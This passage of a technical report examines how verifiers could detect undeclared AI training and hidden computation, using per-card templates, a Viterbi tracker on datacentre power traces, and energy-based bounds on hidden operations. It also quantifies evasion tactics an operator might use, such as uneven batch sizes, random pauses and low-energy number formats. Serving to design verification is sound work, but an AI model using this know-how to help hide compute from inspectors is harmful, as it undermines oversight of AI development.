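The check suits an operator that runs a few stable jobs. A cloud provider's customers may run a chatbot one day and a weather model the next, and the verifier would need a recording of each kind of job. If 2,000 customers each started one new kind of job a month, inspectors would have to witness about 67 new jobs a day. If each job had to be recorded on three different days, they would have to attend about 200 sessions a day. Without those recordings, legal jobs would keep the monitor in alarm most of the time.

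Each job added to the reference also widens the range of readings the detector accepts, which makes undeclared work easier to hide. Kimpson did not test the method with more than three kinds of declared work. Cloud customers also train models legitimately, and once the reference includes some training, the detector may accept other training that resembles it. Kimpson found that full fine-tuning in the reference hid full fine-tuning in a separate run. If an agreement allowed small training runs and banned large ones, a check on individual cards could easily miss the difference.

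The provider could make its work easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to run inference on a fairly small number of popular models. A provider could reserve chips for those services, declare them and keep them under the check. For non-AI jobs, Baker and colleagues suggest using other types of chip, or having the verifier identify the job from its code or by a method designed for it. A training classifier might be better suited to the remaining chips. Kimpson's classifier raised no alarms in 57 minutes of non-AI work, although it had been trained on similar jobs.

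Kimpson regards the need to declare everything as partly a strength. Abnormal behaviour is hard to recognise when almost anything is normal, but an agreement can define any undeclared job as abnormal. This condition is reasonable for a government project or a large AI company, but it would change the business of a public cloud, because customers could no longer run whatever they liked without giving notice.

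### The warhead in the missile

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a treaty limited the number of nuclear warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object offered for dismantlement was a real warhead without learning its design. Yan and Glaser describe two ways to do this in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. In the attribute approach, inspectors test for general properties, such as containing more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. In the template approach, they record the radiation from a warhead they believe to be real and compare later objects with that recording. A classifier that looks for training resembles the attribute approach, and the declared-work check resembles the template approach.

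Researchers generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes and suited to a regime with many items of the same type. Attributes are better suited to items of different types that share some features. The first case resembles a company with a few large services, and the second resembles a public cloud.

The main weakness is also the same. If the first warhead is a fake, every matching fake will pass. Yan and Glaser call establishing its authenticity the most fundamental challenge of the method. One solution is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a missile site and choose a warhead at random from the missiles on duty. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that they could expect this warhead to be real because the country's nuclear deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles.

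An AI verifier could try something similar by arriving unannounced and recording a chatbot service while customers are using it. The operator could not easily substitute a fake service, because customers would notice. But the card could also be training at the same time, as in Kimpson's side-by-side runs, where training used the capacity that genuine inference left free. A deployed warhead only has to be genuine to serve as a template, but a recording of declared work must also contain no other work, and serving real customers does not guarantee that.

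Templates for AI work also go out of date sooner than templates for warheads. One template can serve for all warheads of a type, but an AI operator can change its model or software at any time. The verifier would then have to record a new template and establish its authenticity again, and each new recording would give the operator another chance to contaminate the reference.

An AI verifier's task is easier than a warhead inspector's in one respect, because the verifier may be able to run another company's program, while the inspector can't build another country's warhead. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier record the reference on its own hardware, which would give the operator no chance to train during the recording. The manufacturer could still have planted a hidden flaw in that hardware, and the recording would have to match the same work on the operator's chips. Kimpson's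 four-minute references often failed to match the same kind of work on the same card a few days later. He used only one card, so his experiment does not show whether even a longer recording from one H200 would match the same work on another.

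## Can one meter on a rack or a building detect training?

The detectors described so far need a probe on every card, or readings from every card's sensors. At a site with 50,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to install and guard 50,000 probes. A verifier could instead meter the cable that supplies a rack or the whole building. The pauses of a synchronised training run add up to a visible rhythm in the power measured there. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When the operator hid nothing, the detector recognised training in at least 96% of five-minute windows.

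A computer model generated every power trace behind that figure, so the figure's reliability depends on how closely the model resembles a real site.

### What the simulation assumes

The training part of the model comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu's study of grid stability. In it, power drops by 30% during each exchange of gradients. Each run has its own frequency, drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second, and the length of individual steps varies by about 10%. Ko and Zhu based these numbers on reports of grid oscillations near one cycle a second and on published GPU measurements. Researchers at Meta and Amazon's cloud division reviewed the resulting profiles and found them consistent with their own experience.

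The assumed mix of jobs has less support. Ko and Zhu assume that one large job takes 90% of the power used for AI, smaller training jobs take 5% in total, and fine-tuning jobs take the other 5%. They call this split an educated estimate.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham had to build their own model of inference because the work they built on did not include one. They modeled decode as a steady load with random fluctuations and prefill as short bursts. The model's structure follows published descriptions of serving software, but they chose the size of the fluctuations themselves and did not check the result against measured traces. They deliberately made the fluctuations large, so that inference varies more than training in the frequency range they search, but without a regular rhythm. They also treated a site's inference as a single server, although the fluctuations of many independent servers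 would mostly cancel. Both choices make training harder to detect. However, the main test leaves out periodic inference, which occurs in practice, and this makes detection easier.

The test compares two simulated versions of the same site. In the permitted version, inference takes 90% of the AI power, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the other, one large training run replaces all of the inference. A real operator might well keep serving customers and add a smaller hidden run, which would be harder to detect. The simulated set of jobs also stays fixed, whereas jobs at real sites arrive and leave over hours or days (*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers*, 2026).

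### Why a test for one frequency fails

The simplest way to find a rhythm is to compute the recording's spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency, and look for a sharp peak. This works only if the rhythm is steady.

The time per step is rarely constant in a large run, because every step waits for the slowest accelerator. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature alone changes the speed by 1 to 2% over a day. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied five months of training at ByteDance and found that faulty hardware is not always the cause of slow workers. Limiting the power of a single GPU can also slow a whole job, and the other GPUs then draw less power while they wait, according to *Provisioning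 to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026).

Such drift flattens the peak. A five-minute recording can separate frequencies about 0.003 cycles a second apart. If a perfectly regular rhythm began to drift between 0.95 and 1.05 cycles a second, its power would spread over about 30 such intervals, and the peak would be roughly 30 times lower. In the simulation, the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of training windows with no drift, 59% with a typical drift of 0.1 cycles a second, and 23% with a typical drift of 0.4.

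### Following a rhythm that moves

Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore used a Viterbi tracker, which can follow a rhythm that changes slowly. Researchers developed this method, which is based on the Viterbi algorithm, for passive sonar and later used it to search for gravitational waves.

The tracker splits a five-minute recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before. It computes a spectrum for each frame and divides the range from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second into 23 bands.

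Next, it measures how far each band stands out from the others in the same frame:

*L* = ln(power in the band ÷ median power of all the bands)

A band with the median power scores 0, and a band with 7.4 times the median scores 2. The tracker compares each frame only with itself, so a slow rise in the site's total power does not look like a rhythm.

Finally, the tracker looks for a path through the frames, choosing one band in each. A good path stays on bands that stand out and does not jump around much. The score of the recording is

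*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − *λ* Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

Here *N* is the number of frames, and *k*ⱼ is the band that the path occupies in frame *j*. The first sum adds up how far the path's bands stand out. The second adds up how many bands the path moves from each frame to the next, and *λ*, which the researchers set to 1, is the penalty for each band moved. "Max" means that the score is that of the best possible path. Dividing by *N* makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

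Suppose the band containing the rhythm always scores 2 points and every other band scores 0. If the rhythm moves up by one band and stays there, a path that follows it loses 1 point once and gains 2 in every later frame. If the rhythm jumps two bands away for a single frame and then returns, following it loses 4 points and gains only 2, so the best path stays in the original band. In a recording of random fluctuations, some bands stand out in every frame, but they are scattered, so a path that connects them loses many points.

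There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm instead works through the frames in order, keeping only the best path that ends at each band, since a worse path to the same band can never become part of the best overall path.

The tracker flags a window as training when *V* exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of windows from the permitted site would exceed it. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a permitted site would produce about three false alarms a day. At that setting, the tracker detected every training window with a drift of up to 0.4 cycles a second, 99% at 0.8, and 96% at 1.5. A slowdown of tens of percent shifts a rhythm of one cycle a second by only a few tenths of a cycle a second, so ordinary drift should hardly matter.

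The researchers also ran an idealised test using the average spectrum of both versions of the site, which no real verifier would have. It detected every window, so lacking this information lowers the tracker's detection rate by at most 4 percentage points. The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only two false alarms in 200 permitted windows. The true rate for the same simulated site could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

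### What the meter has to record

The tracker works only if the meter both takes at least two readings a second and averages each reading over no more than half a second.

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds while its accelerators compute, then 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds while they exchange gradients, and repeats this every second. A reading averaged over one second always covers 0.7 seconds of the high level and 0.3 seconds of the low one, no matter when it starts:

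0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 megawatts

Every reading is therefore 91, as it would be for a steady load, and taking more readings would not reveal the rhythm. A half-second reading is 100 if it falls entirely within the computing phase and 82 if it includes the whole pause, so readings this short can show the alternation between the two.

In the simulation, the tracker detected 94% of runs with half-second averages but 32% with one-second averages, even at 20 readings a second. The runs it still detected probably had rhythms well away from one cycle a second, which one-second averaging weakens but does not erase. With one reading a second and no averaging, it detected 33%.

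Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter has no anti-aliasing filter. A rhythm of 1.4 cycles a second therefore appears in the recording as a false rhythm of 0.6 cycles a second, which the tracker can follow just as well. A sharp filter would remove the 1.4-cycle rhythm, so a meter with one would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

The wiring between the accelerators and the meter can also suppress certain frequencies. Detection barely changed when the wiring halved the rhythm's strength, but it fell to between 45% and 63% when the wiring removed 90% or more of the variation at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles a second.

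None of this requires an unusual instrument, but the meters data centres already have may be too slow, so a verifier should expect to bring its own. For example, the polling system described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reads critical equipment at most once every three seconds.

### What it costs to hide

The researchers then considered an operator who knows how the detector works, including its threshold, and changes the training run to evade it. They tried eight strategies at a total of 46 settings. Seven of the eight hid a large share of windows from the fixed-frequency tests, and one hid 88% without slowing training. The tracker, however, detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of the 46 settings.

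Two of the three exceptions used random pauses between steps. They hid at most 24% of windows, and training took 159% longer. The third varied the amount of work per step widely, which hid 55% of windows without slowing training. A second form of uneven work, which the researchers tried afterwards, hid 73%.

Uneven work does have a cost, but it shows up in what the model learns. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, with diminishing returns. A standard approximation puts the progress from one update, as a fraction of the most that an update could achieve, at

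progress = *B* ÷ (*B* + *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ)

where *B* is the size of the batch and *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ reflects how much the gradient varies from one example to another. The researchers measured *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ at about 14 in their own training runs, counting in the small batches that a chip processes at one time. An update based on 8 of these achieves 36% of the possible progress, and one based on 64 achieves 82%. Eight times as much data therefore yields only about 2.3 times as much progress. When some steps are very large, the run uses up a lot of data on updates that add little.

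A small language model with 30 million weights was trained on 400 million tokens to measure directly how uneven work affects the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. The form of uneven work that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computation to reach the same loss, and the form that hid 73% needed 93% more.

The better disguise also adds less overhead, so an informed operator would have no reason to accept 267%. Tuning the training settings separately for ordinary and disguised training reduced the better disguise's overhead from 93% to 81%. At 81%, a month-long run would take almost two months or need almost twice as many chips.

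Nobody knows whether the loss would be the same for a very large model. The formula predicts that the loss shrinks as *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ grows relative to the batch. For the first form of uneven work, it predicts 184% more computation if *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ is 8 and 53% more if it is 128. The formula is only a rough guide, since at the measured *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ it predicts 163% instead of the observed 267%.

Some of the failed strategies might work better at a real site than they did in the simulation. The tracker detected every window even when the main run took only 20% of the AI power, but the rest went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms, so this does not show that the tracker could find a small run among a large amount of inference. In a separate test, more elaborate classifiers detected every run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work, but the researchers report no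 test with a smaller share.

Filling the pauses with extra work also did not hide training in the simulation, although *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that this kind of smoothing software completely removed training's power pulses on a real cluster. The smaller training jobs may explain this difference too, because their rhythms remain in the simulated trace after the main rhythm is gone.

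### Adding up the evidence over a day

A verifier can combine evidence from many five-minute windows, so it may still detect a training run that lasts for weeks even if 73% of the windows are hidden. It needs a stricter rule than raising an alarm at the first flagged window, because with a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a permitted site would have a 94% chance of at least one false alarm in a day.

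Kimpson, Baker and Graham use a running total that the verifier can check at any time. They first compare each window's score with those of 5,000 windows from the permitted site and calculate *p*, which is roughly the share that scored at least as high. They then convert *p* into a factor:

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

A window that scores in the top 1% has a factor of 5, while a typical permitted window, with *p* at 0.5, has a factor of about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors as windows come in and raises an alarm if the product ever passes 1,000. Five windows in a row from the top 1% would trigger the alarm, since 5⁵ is 3,125.

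The chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, no matter how long the verifier watches or how often it looks. On permitted work, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the average factor exactly 1, as in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 coins, and the same limit applies to the test. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

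The researchers tested 200 simulated runs under each form of uneven work:

| | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computation to reach the same loss | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

Monitoring for longer would hardly improve the 87% detection rate. Of the 26 runs that went undetected for a day, 25 produced factors that did not grow on average, so this test would never have detected them.

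The 87% is also an average over rhythms that the researchers chose at random, but an operator can choose one that is harder to detect. The hardest runs to detect had between 0.9 and 1.3 cycles a second, a range that should contain about 80 of the 200 runs. If all 26 runs that escaped detection were in that range, an operator who aimed for it would escape about a third of the time. The verifier could also improve the tracker by adding up the evidence from all paths instead of using only the best one. This raised detection of the second form from 28% to 36% of windows, but the researchers did not test it over a whole day.

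The limit on false alarms assumes that the scores of successive permitted windows are independent. At a real site, a permitted job with a steady rhythm might run all night and produce high scores one after another. The product could then pass 1,000 in less than half an hour. Before relying on the test, a verifier would need long recordings of the site from periods when it was known not to be training.

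### Permitted work with a similar rhythm

The tracker detects a regular rhythm, whether or not training produces it. The researchers simulated five loads that have a training-like rhythm but do not produce a trained model, including a repeating non-AI calculation, an inference service whose requests arrive in regular waves, and an oscillating power controller. Three classifiers, each combining several features of the power trace, labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. More elaborate analysis of the same trace will not solve the problem, because no detector can distinguish two jobs with identical power traces.

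The researchers designed these loads to resemble training, so the result does not show how common such loads are in practice. Two likely real examples are bulk inference, such as running a model through a large set of test questions, and a group of servers that performs only prefill. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* predicts smaller power swings from inference than from training because fewer servers work in sync. But the tracker measures how much a rhythm stands out from the rest of the trace, so even small swings might trigger it.

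Gravitational-wave researchers keep a list of the rhythms that their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches. A verifier could keep a similar list for each site. Inspectors would need access to the site's equipment to compile it. An operator who knew the list could also give its training run one of the listed rhythms to hide it.

A bigger difficulty is that the tracker would also detect training that an agreement might allow, such as fine-tuning or runs below a set limit. It cannot identify which run produced a rhythm or measure how much computation that run has used. In the simulation, the small permitted jobs together used only 10% of the AI power, and the researchers set the detection threshold with those jobs running. The tracker would probably be of little use at a site that legitimately used half of its power for training.

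### Slow, asynchronous and scattered training

The tracker searches for rhythms that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but the rhythms of real training runs can be much slower. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trace from a large training job whose strongest variation is between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, or one cycle every 0.3 to 5 seconds, which overlaps well with the search range. But *EasyRider* uses a trace whose largest dips are about 22 seconds apart, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives the usual length of a step as one to ten seconds. Some operators' runs would therefore fall outside the search range even if the operators were not trying to hide them.

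The tracker might still catch some of these runs, because a power trace that rises and falls abruptly also contains faster components at multiples of its basic frequency. If computation takes up 80% of each step, the component at twice the basic frequency is 81% as strong as the basic one, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. A run that repeats every four seconds would then have a strong component at 0.5 cycles a second, inside the search range. The faster components would not help much with dips 22 seconds apart, because the tracker's 16-second frames are shorter than one cycle.

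A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. To cover 22-second cycles as thoroughly as one-second cycles, it would need frames of about six minutes and windows of almost two hours, which is acceptable for a run that lasts weeks. But cooling systems also vary in cycles longer than 10 seconds, so false alarms might become more common.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham argue that deliberately slowing the rhythm of training updates makes training less efficient, because the operator has to process more data before each update and the model eventually learns less from that data. This should discourage operators whose updates would otherwise be frequent enough to detect. It does not affect operators whose training steps are already slow, or those using reinforcement learning, where several minutes can pass between updates.

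Asynchronous training is even harder to detect because the accelerators do not wait for one another before the weights change, so they have no shared pause. Choukse and colleagues note that such methods avoid the large power swings but tend to make the model less accurate or slower to train. The simulation includes a run labelled asynchronous, but that run still has repeated steps, with a rhythm that drifts and slips. Two of the three classifiers detected it in 59% and 47% of windows, and the third detected it in every window. The simulation did not include a run with no common steps.

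An operator might also spread one run over several buildings, and Choukse and colleagues mention jobs that extend over more than one data centre on the same grid. If all the sites pause together, each site's meter should record the same rhythm, though faintly wherever the run uses only a small part of the site's power. A verifier with meters at every site could check whether the rhythms speed up and slow down at the same moments, which would be good evidence of a single run. If the sites exchange their results only occasionally, each could have its own rhythm. The meters might then detect training in every building without showing that it was all the same run, which a verifier would need to know to enforce a limit on the computation used for one model.

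## How much hidden computing does a power reading leave room for?

To check compliance with a rule that limits training to 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, a verifier has to count operations as well as recognise the type of work. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier could in principle estimate the count by dividing the energy a chip used by the energy per operation. This works fairly well when the operator cooperates, but an operator who wants to hide work can change the energy per operation, which makes the count very uncertain.

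### Estimates with a cooperative operator

In 2026, a researcher tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an NVIDIA GPU. The estimate subtracts everything that is not arithmetic from the measured energy and divides what remains:

operations ≈ (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher fitted the constants to 14 small language-model training jobs with known operation counts, tested the formula on seven others, and repeated this for 200 random splits of the 21 jobs. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits at least one job was off by more than 10%.

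The researcher then moved to two V100s, older data-centre GPUs that companies once used to train leading models. Over 88 jobs, the median error was 15.1%. Using power alone, without the readings of memory and link traffic, reduced it to 12.9%, and a small neural network given all the signals reached 10.4%.

These results depend on a lot of access. The estimator did not use the code of the jobs it was tested on, but it read power from the boards' own sensors, and the researcher calibrated it on the same machine with jobs whose operation counts were known. Power alone was probably enough for the estimates because the jobs were so similar. All were training, all those on one machine used the same number format, and all kept the chip busy at least 80% of the time.

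The researcher also acted as a dishonest operator who could change the training job but not the readings, and who could use at most twice the normal GPU time. The most effective disguise raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case the estimate was 41% too low, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would have been estimated at 5.9 × 10²⁴. Another disguise made the monitoring program count one job as four smaller ones, each of which could then fall under a threshold. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest jobs but also the easiest to fool.

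Enskat and Wiesner show that knowing a job's settings can make an estimate much more accurate. They fitted straight lines relating power to the speed of useful arithmetic, using data from almost 3,000 training runs. The average error in power fell from about 10% with one line for each GPU model to about 1% with a separate line for each number format and batch size.

The same error matters more when a verifier estimates operations from power. On the A100, power rose by about 4.5 watts for each percentage point of the chip's top speed. With the largest batches, the chip drew 307 watts and ran at 28% of its top speed. A 10% error in power would then be 31 watts, which corresponds to 7 percentage points of top speed, or a quarter of the arithmetic the chip was doing. Knowing the format and batch size would reduce this to a few percent, but the verifier would have to get them from the operator.

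Counters inside the chip measure computation more directly than power readings do. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that NVIDIA uses on its own clusters. It estimates utilisation by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active by the current clock speed as a fraction of the maximum. In controlled tests on two GPU models, the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation. A verifier could use this method only if the operator could not alter the counters.

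Pedersen and colleagues also found that an honest declaration can be badly wrong. In one training job on 288 GPUs, the training software miscounted the operations of an unusual model design and calculated that the job was using 54% of the chips' top speed, but the counters showed 26%. A verifier who compared an energy estimate with that job's declaration would have found a large discrepancy even though no one had cheated.

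### Why the energy per operation varies

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues ask how much undeclared work an operator could run before its energy use became suspicious. They write a chip's power as

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the overhead, meaning power that the chip draws whether or not it computes.

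A chip uses energy for computation mainly when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, because each switch charges or discharges a small part of the circuit. The energy per operation therefore depends on how much circuitry switches and on the supply voltage:

*r* ≈ *κ* × *α* × *C* × *V*²

Here *κ* depends on the number format, *α* on the data values and *C* on memory use, and *V* is the voltage. Clock speed does not appear because a faster clock increases operations and switching per second in the same proportion, so the energy of each operation stays the same unless the voltage also changes.

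To measure these factors, Kimpson and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication of fixed size on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25.

**Number format** had the largest effect, a factor of 13.5 between 32-bit numbers and 8-bit integers. Narrower numbers need less circuitry for each multiplication, and newer chips offer even narrower formats. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a Blackwell chip drew 16.75 watts in a test with 4-bit numbers and about 46 watts with 8-bit numbers.

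**Data values** changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. Multiplying varied numbers causes much more switching than multiplying zeros by zeros. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had already found that an A100's power could vary by up to 67% when the same calculation used different numbers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the higher-power case also ran about 4% slower, so each operation used about 74% more energy. In another study it cites, power changed by nearly 40% while the running time stayed the same, so a verifier could not count on timing to reveal such a change.

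**Memory use** made a difference of only 4% in this test, because a large matrix multiplication uses each number it fetches many times. Memory use matters far more during decode. By the H100 figures in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), a 16-bit operation takes 0.52 picojoules, but fetching the weights adds about 93 picojoules per operation when the chip serves a single user.

*Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that users can choose a GPU's clock speed but not its **voltage**, which the hardware lowers when the clock slows. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5, between the lowest and highest voltages. They could not measure this factor because the computing centre did not allow them to fix the clock speed.

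Sharma and colleagues saved 28% of the energy by lowering clocks in a run with separate pools of chips, where each pool could wait at a lower clock while the other worked. When the same chips took turns at both jobs, the savings were 5 to 12%. An operator could use the saved energy for undeclared work and keep total consumption the same as in an ordinary run.

Baker and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2025. They suggested that measurements might give the verifier only a list of possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. The operator would then account for the chip by producing the results of one possibility on the list.

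Even that could leave room for hidden work. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could claim that the first did 100 units of A and the second did 100 of B, when in fact the first did 200 of B and the second did 200 of A. It could show results for everything it claimed and hide the other 100 units of each job. Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring operators to assign jobs to servers efficiently, which would make the wasteful assignment in the example an unacceptable explanation.

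### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier has a perfect meter that the operator cannot falsify. They also assume the operator ran the declared work in the declared number format, which the verifier would have to confirm by other means. In their analysis, the operator controls everything else.

The analysis uses only the total energy over a period. If the operator can vary the energy per operation from moment to moment, the shape of the power trace gives no further information about the number of operations. The verifier therefore needs a meter that registers steady power, which the current probe Kimpson used to check declarations does not.

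Suppose an operator declares *D* operations, and the verifier knows only that each took between *r*ₗₒw and *r*ₕᵢgₕ joules. An honest run could have used as much as

*r*ₕᵢgₕ × *D* + highest possible overhead

The verifier can't raise an alarm below this level without sometimes accusing an honest operator. But an operator might run the declared work at the lowest cost and keep the overhead low. The difference is energy that it can spend on hidden work. If each hidden operation takes at least *r*ₕᵢddₑₙ joules, then

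hidden operations ≤ [(*r*ₕᵢgₕ − *r*ₗₒw) × *D* + range of overhead energy] ÷ *r*ₕᵢddₑₙ

A verifier knows what the declared work is, so it can narrow the range of energy that work might use. It has much less influence over *r*ₕᵢddₑₙ, because the operator chooses the hidden work and declares nothing about it.

To compare machines, Kimpson and colleagues divide both sides by the machine's capacity, the most operations it could perform in the period in the declared format. The result is the hidden-compute bound, β. A β of 0.5 means that the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to half the machine's capacity. If *h* is the declared utilisation, meaning the declared operations as a fraction of capacity, the energy limit becomes

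*s* × *h* + *b*

where *s* = (*r*ₕᵢgₕ − *r*ₗₒw) ÷ *r*ₕᵢddₑₙ, and *b* is the range of overhead energy divided by *r*ₕᵢddₑₙ times the capacity.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction *h* of the period, which leaves at most 1 − *h*. The hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If it runs *γ* times as fast, the capacity limit is (1 − *h*) × *γ*. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so

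β(*h*) = min[*s* × *h* + *b*, (1 − *h*) × *γ*]

As the declared utilisation rises, the energy limit rises too, because the verifier has to tolerate a larger range of energy. The capacity limit falls, because less time is left. A fully occupied chip has no room for hidden work, and a nearly idle one has plenty of time but little energy to explain it. The worst case is where the two limits are equal:

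*h* = (*γ* − *b*) ÷ (*s* + *γ*)  and  β = *γ* × (*s* + *b*) ÷ (*s* + *γ*)

### The result for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work uses a 16-bit format, the usual choice for training, and that the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. The A100's published top speeds are 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so *γ* is 2.

The 16-bit runs among the 60 combinations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. To measure the energy that hidden work uses, the researchers recorded ten-second periods with the same declared work and different amounts of added 8-bit work. Each added operation raised total energy use by about 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower confidence limit, 0.51. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a figure about 0.26 picojoules higher, because that method counts a share of the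 idle power toward each operation. The card draws that power whether or not it runs hidden work.

For the overhead, they measured the card without any work running. It drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after a heavy calculation. After they allowed for a 5% meter error at both ends, the range was 41.2 watts. The values are then

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

*b* = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

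β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16, at *h* ≈ 0.42

Over one hour, the chip's 16-bit capacity is 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations. The operator declares 42% utilisation, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Those operations alone could have used from about 520,000 to 1,030,000 joules, and the overhead adds 148,000 joules of uncertainty. The total uncertainty of roughly 660,000 joules is enough energy for 1.3 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations, almost three times the declared number. The hidden operations can exceed the chip's 16-bit capacity because they use a format that is twice as fast.

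Pedersen and colleagues describe a utilisation of 35 to 50% as healthy for training, so the worst case, 42%, falls in the range that efficient operators aim for. The clusters they reviewed averaged only about 20%, where the formula gives a β of 0.69. These comparisons are rough, because the paper's figures leave out operations that the software repeats to save memory.

The bound of 1.16 rests on assumptions that favor the operator. One is that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which nobody has shown a real chip can do. The bound also uses the published top speeds, but the researchers' programs reached only 247 trillion 16-bit and 308 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Using these measured speeds lowers the bound to 0.91. Finally, the hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros,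 which computes nothing useful.

The worst case also depends on the purpose of the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit arithmetic unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch. If the verifier is concerned only with hidden training in a 16-bit format, each hidden operation takes at least 0.76 picojoules and *γ* falls to 1, which reduces the worst case to 0.66.

In other ways, 1.16 may be too low. The clock speed varied by no more than 3% while the researchers measured the declared work, but an operator could choose a lower clock speed and voltage. If that reduced the minimum energy needed for both declared and hidden work by a third, the formula would give about 1.5, although a slower clock would also leave less capacity for hidden work.

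Newer chips could also raise the bound. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 7,700 trillion 4-bit operations a second on a B200 and notes that 4-bit numbers can be accurate enough for inference. If the declared format ran at a quarter of that speed, *γ* would be 4, and the worst case would be about 1.56 using the A100's other values. A proper bound for the B200 would require energy measurements that nobody has yet made.

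Kimpson and colleagues also showed in a direct test that an operator can hide at least 41% of an A100's capacity from a verifier who has only a power meter and knows the declared format.

### What more knowledge would add

The bound falls if the verifier learns more about the declared work or can justify assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of the table includes the conditions of the rows above it.

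| What the verifier adds | Condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| A power meter and a check of the number format | The declared work really ran | 1.16 |
| Re-execution of the declared work | The verifier knows the chip's clock and memory use, and its own hardware has nearly the same energy costs | 0.34 |
| A restriction on the kind of hidden work | Each hidden operation costs at least as much as in a realistic language-model calculation | 0.071 |
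| A narrower range of overhead | The card is working throughout, so it is never cold | 0.059 |

Re-execution lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work takes with its real data, so the operator can no longer pass off data that takes little energy to process as data that takes more. The remaining uncertainty is the difference in energy per operation between the two machines, which Kimpson and colleagues assume is 0.05 picojoules. This assumption reduces *s* from 2.14 to about 0.1 and the worst case to 0.34.

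That assumption is reasonable for identical chips. On three other A100s of the same model, the energy values agreed to within 2 to 3%, which would give a β of 0.29 to 0.32. The difference could be larger if the verifier's chip differed from the operator's in generation, firmware or cooling. At 0.2 picojoules, β would be 0.54.

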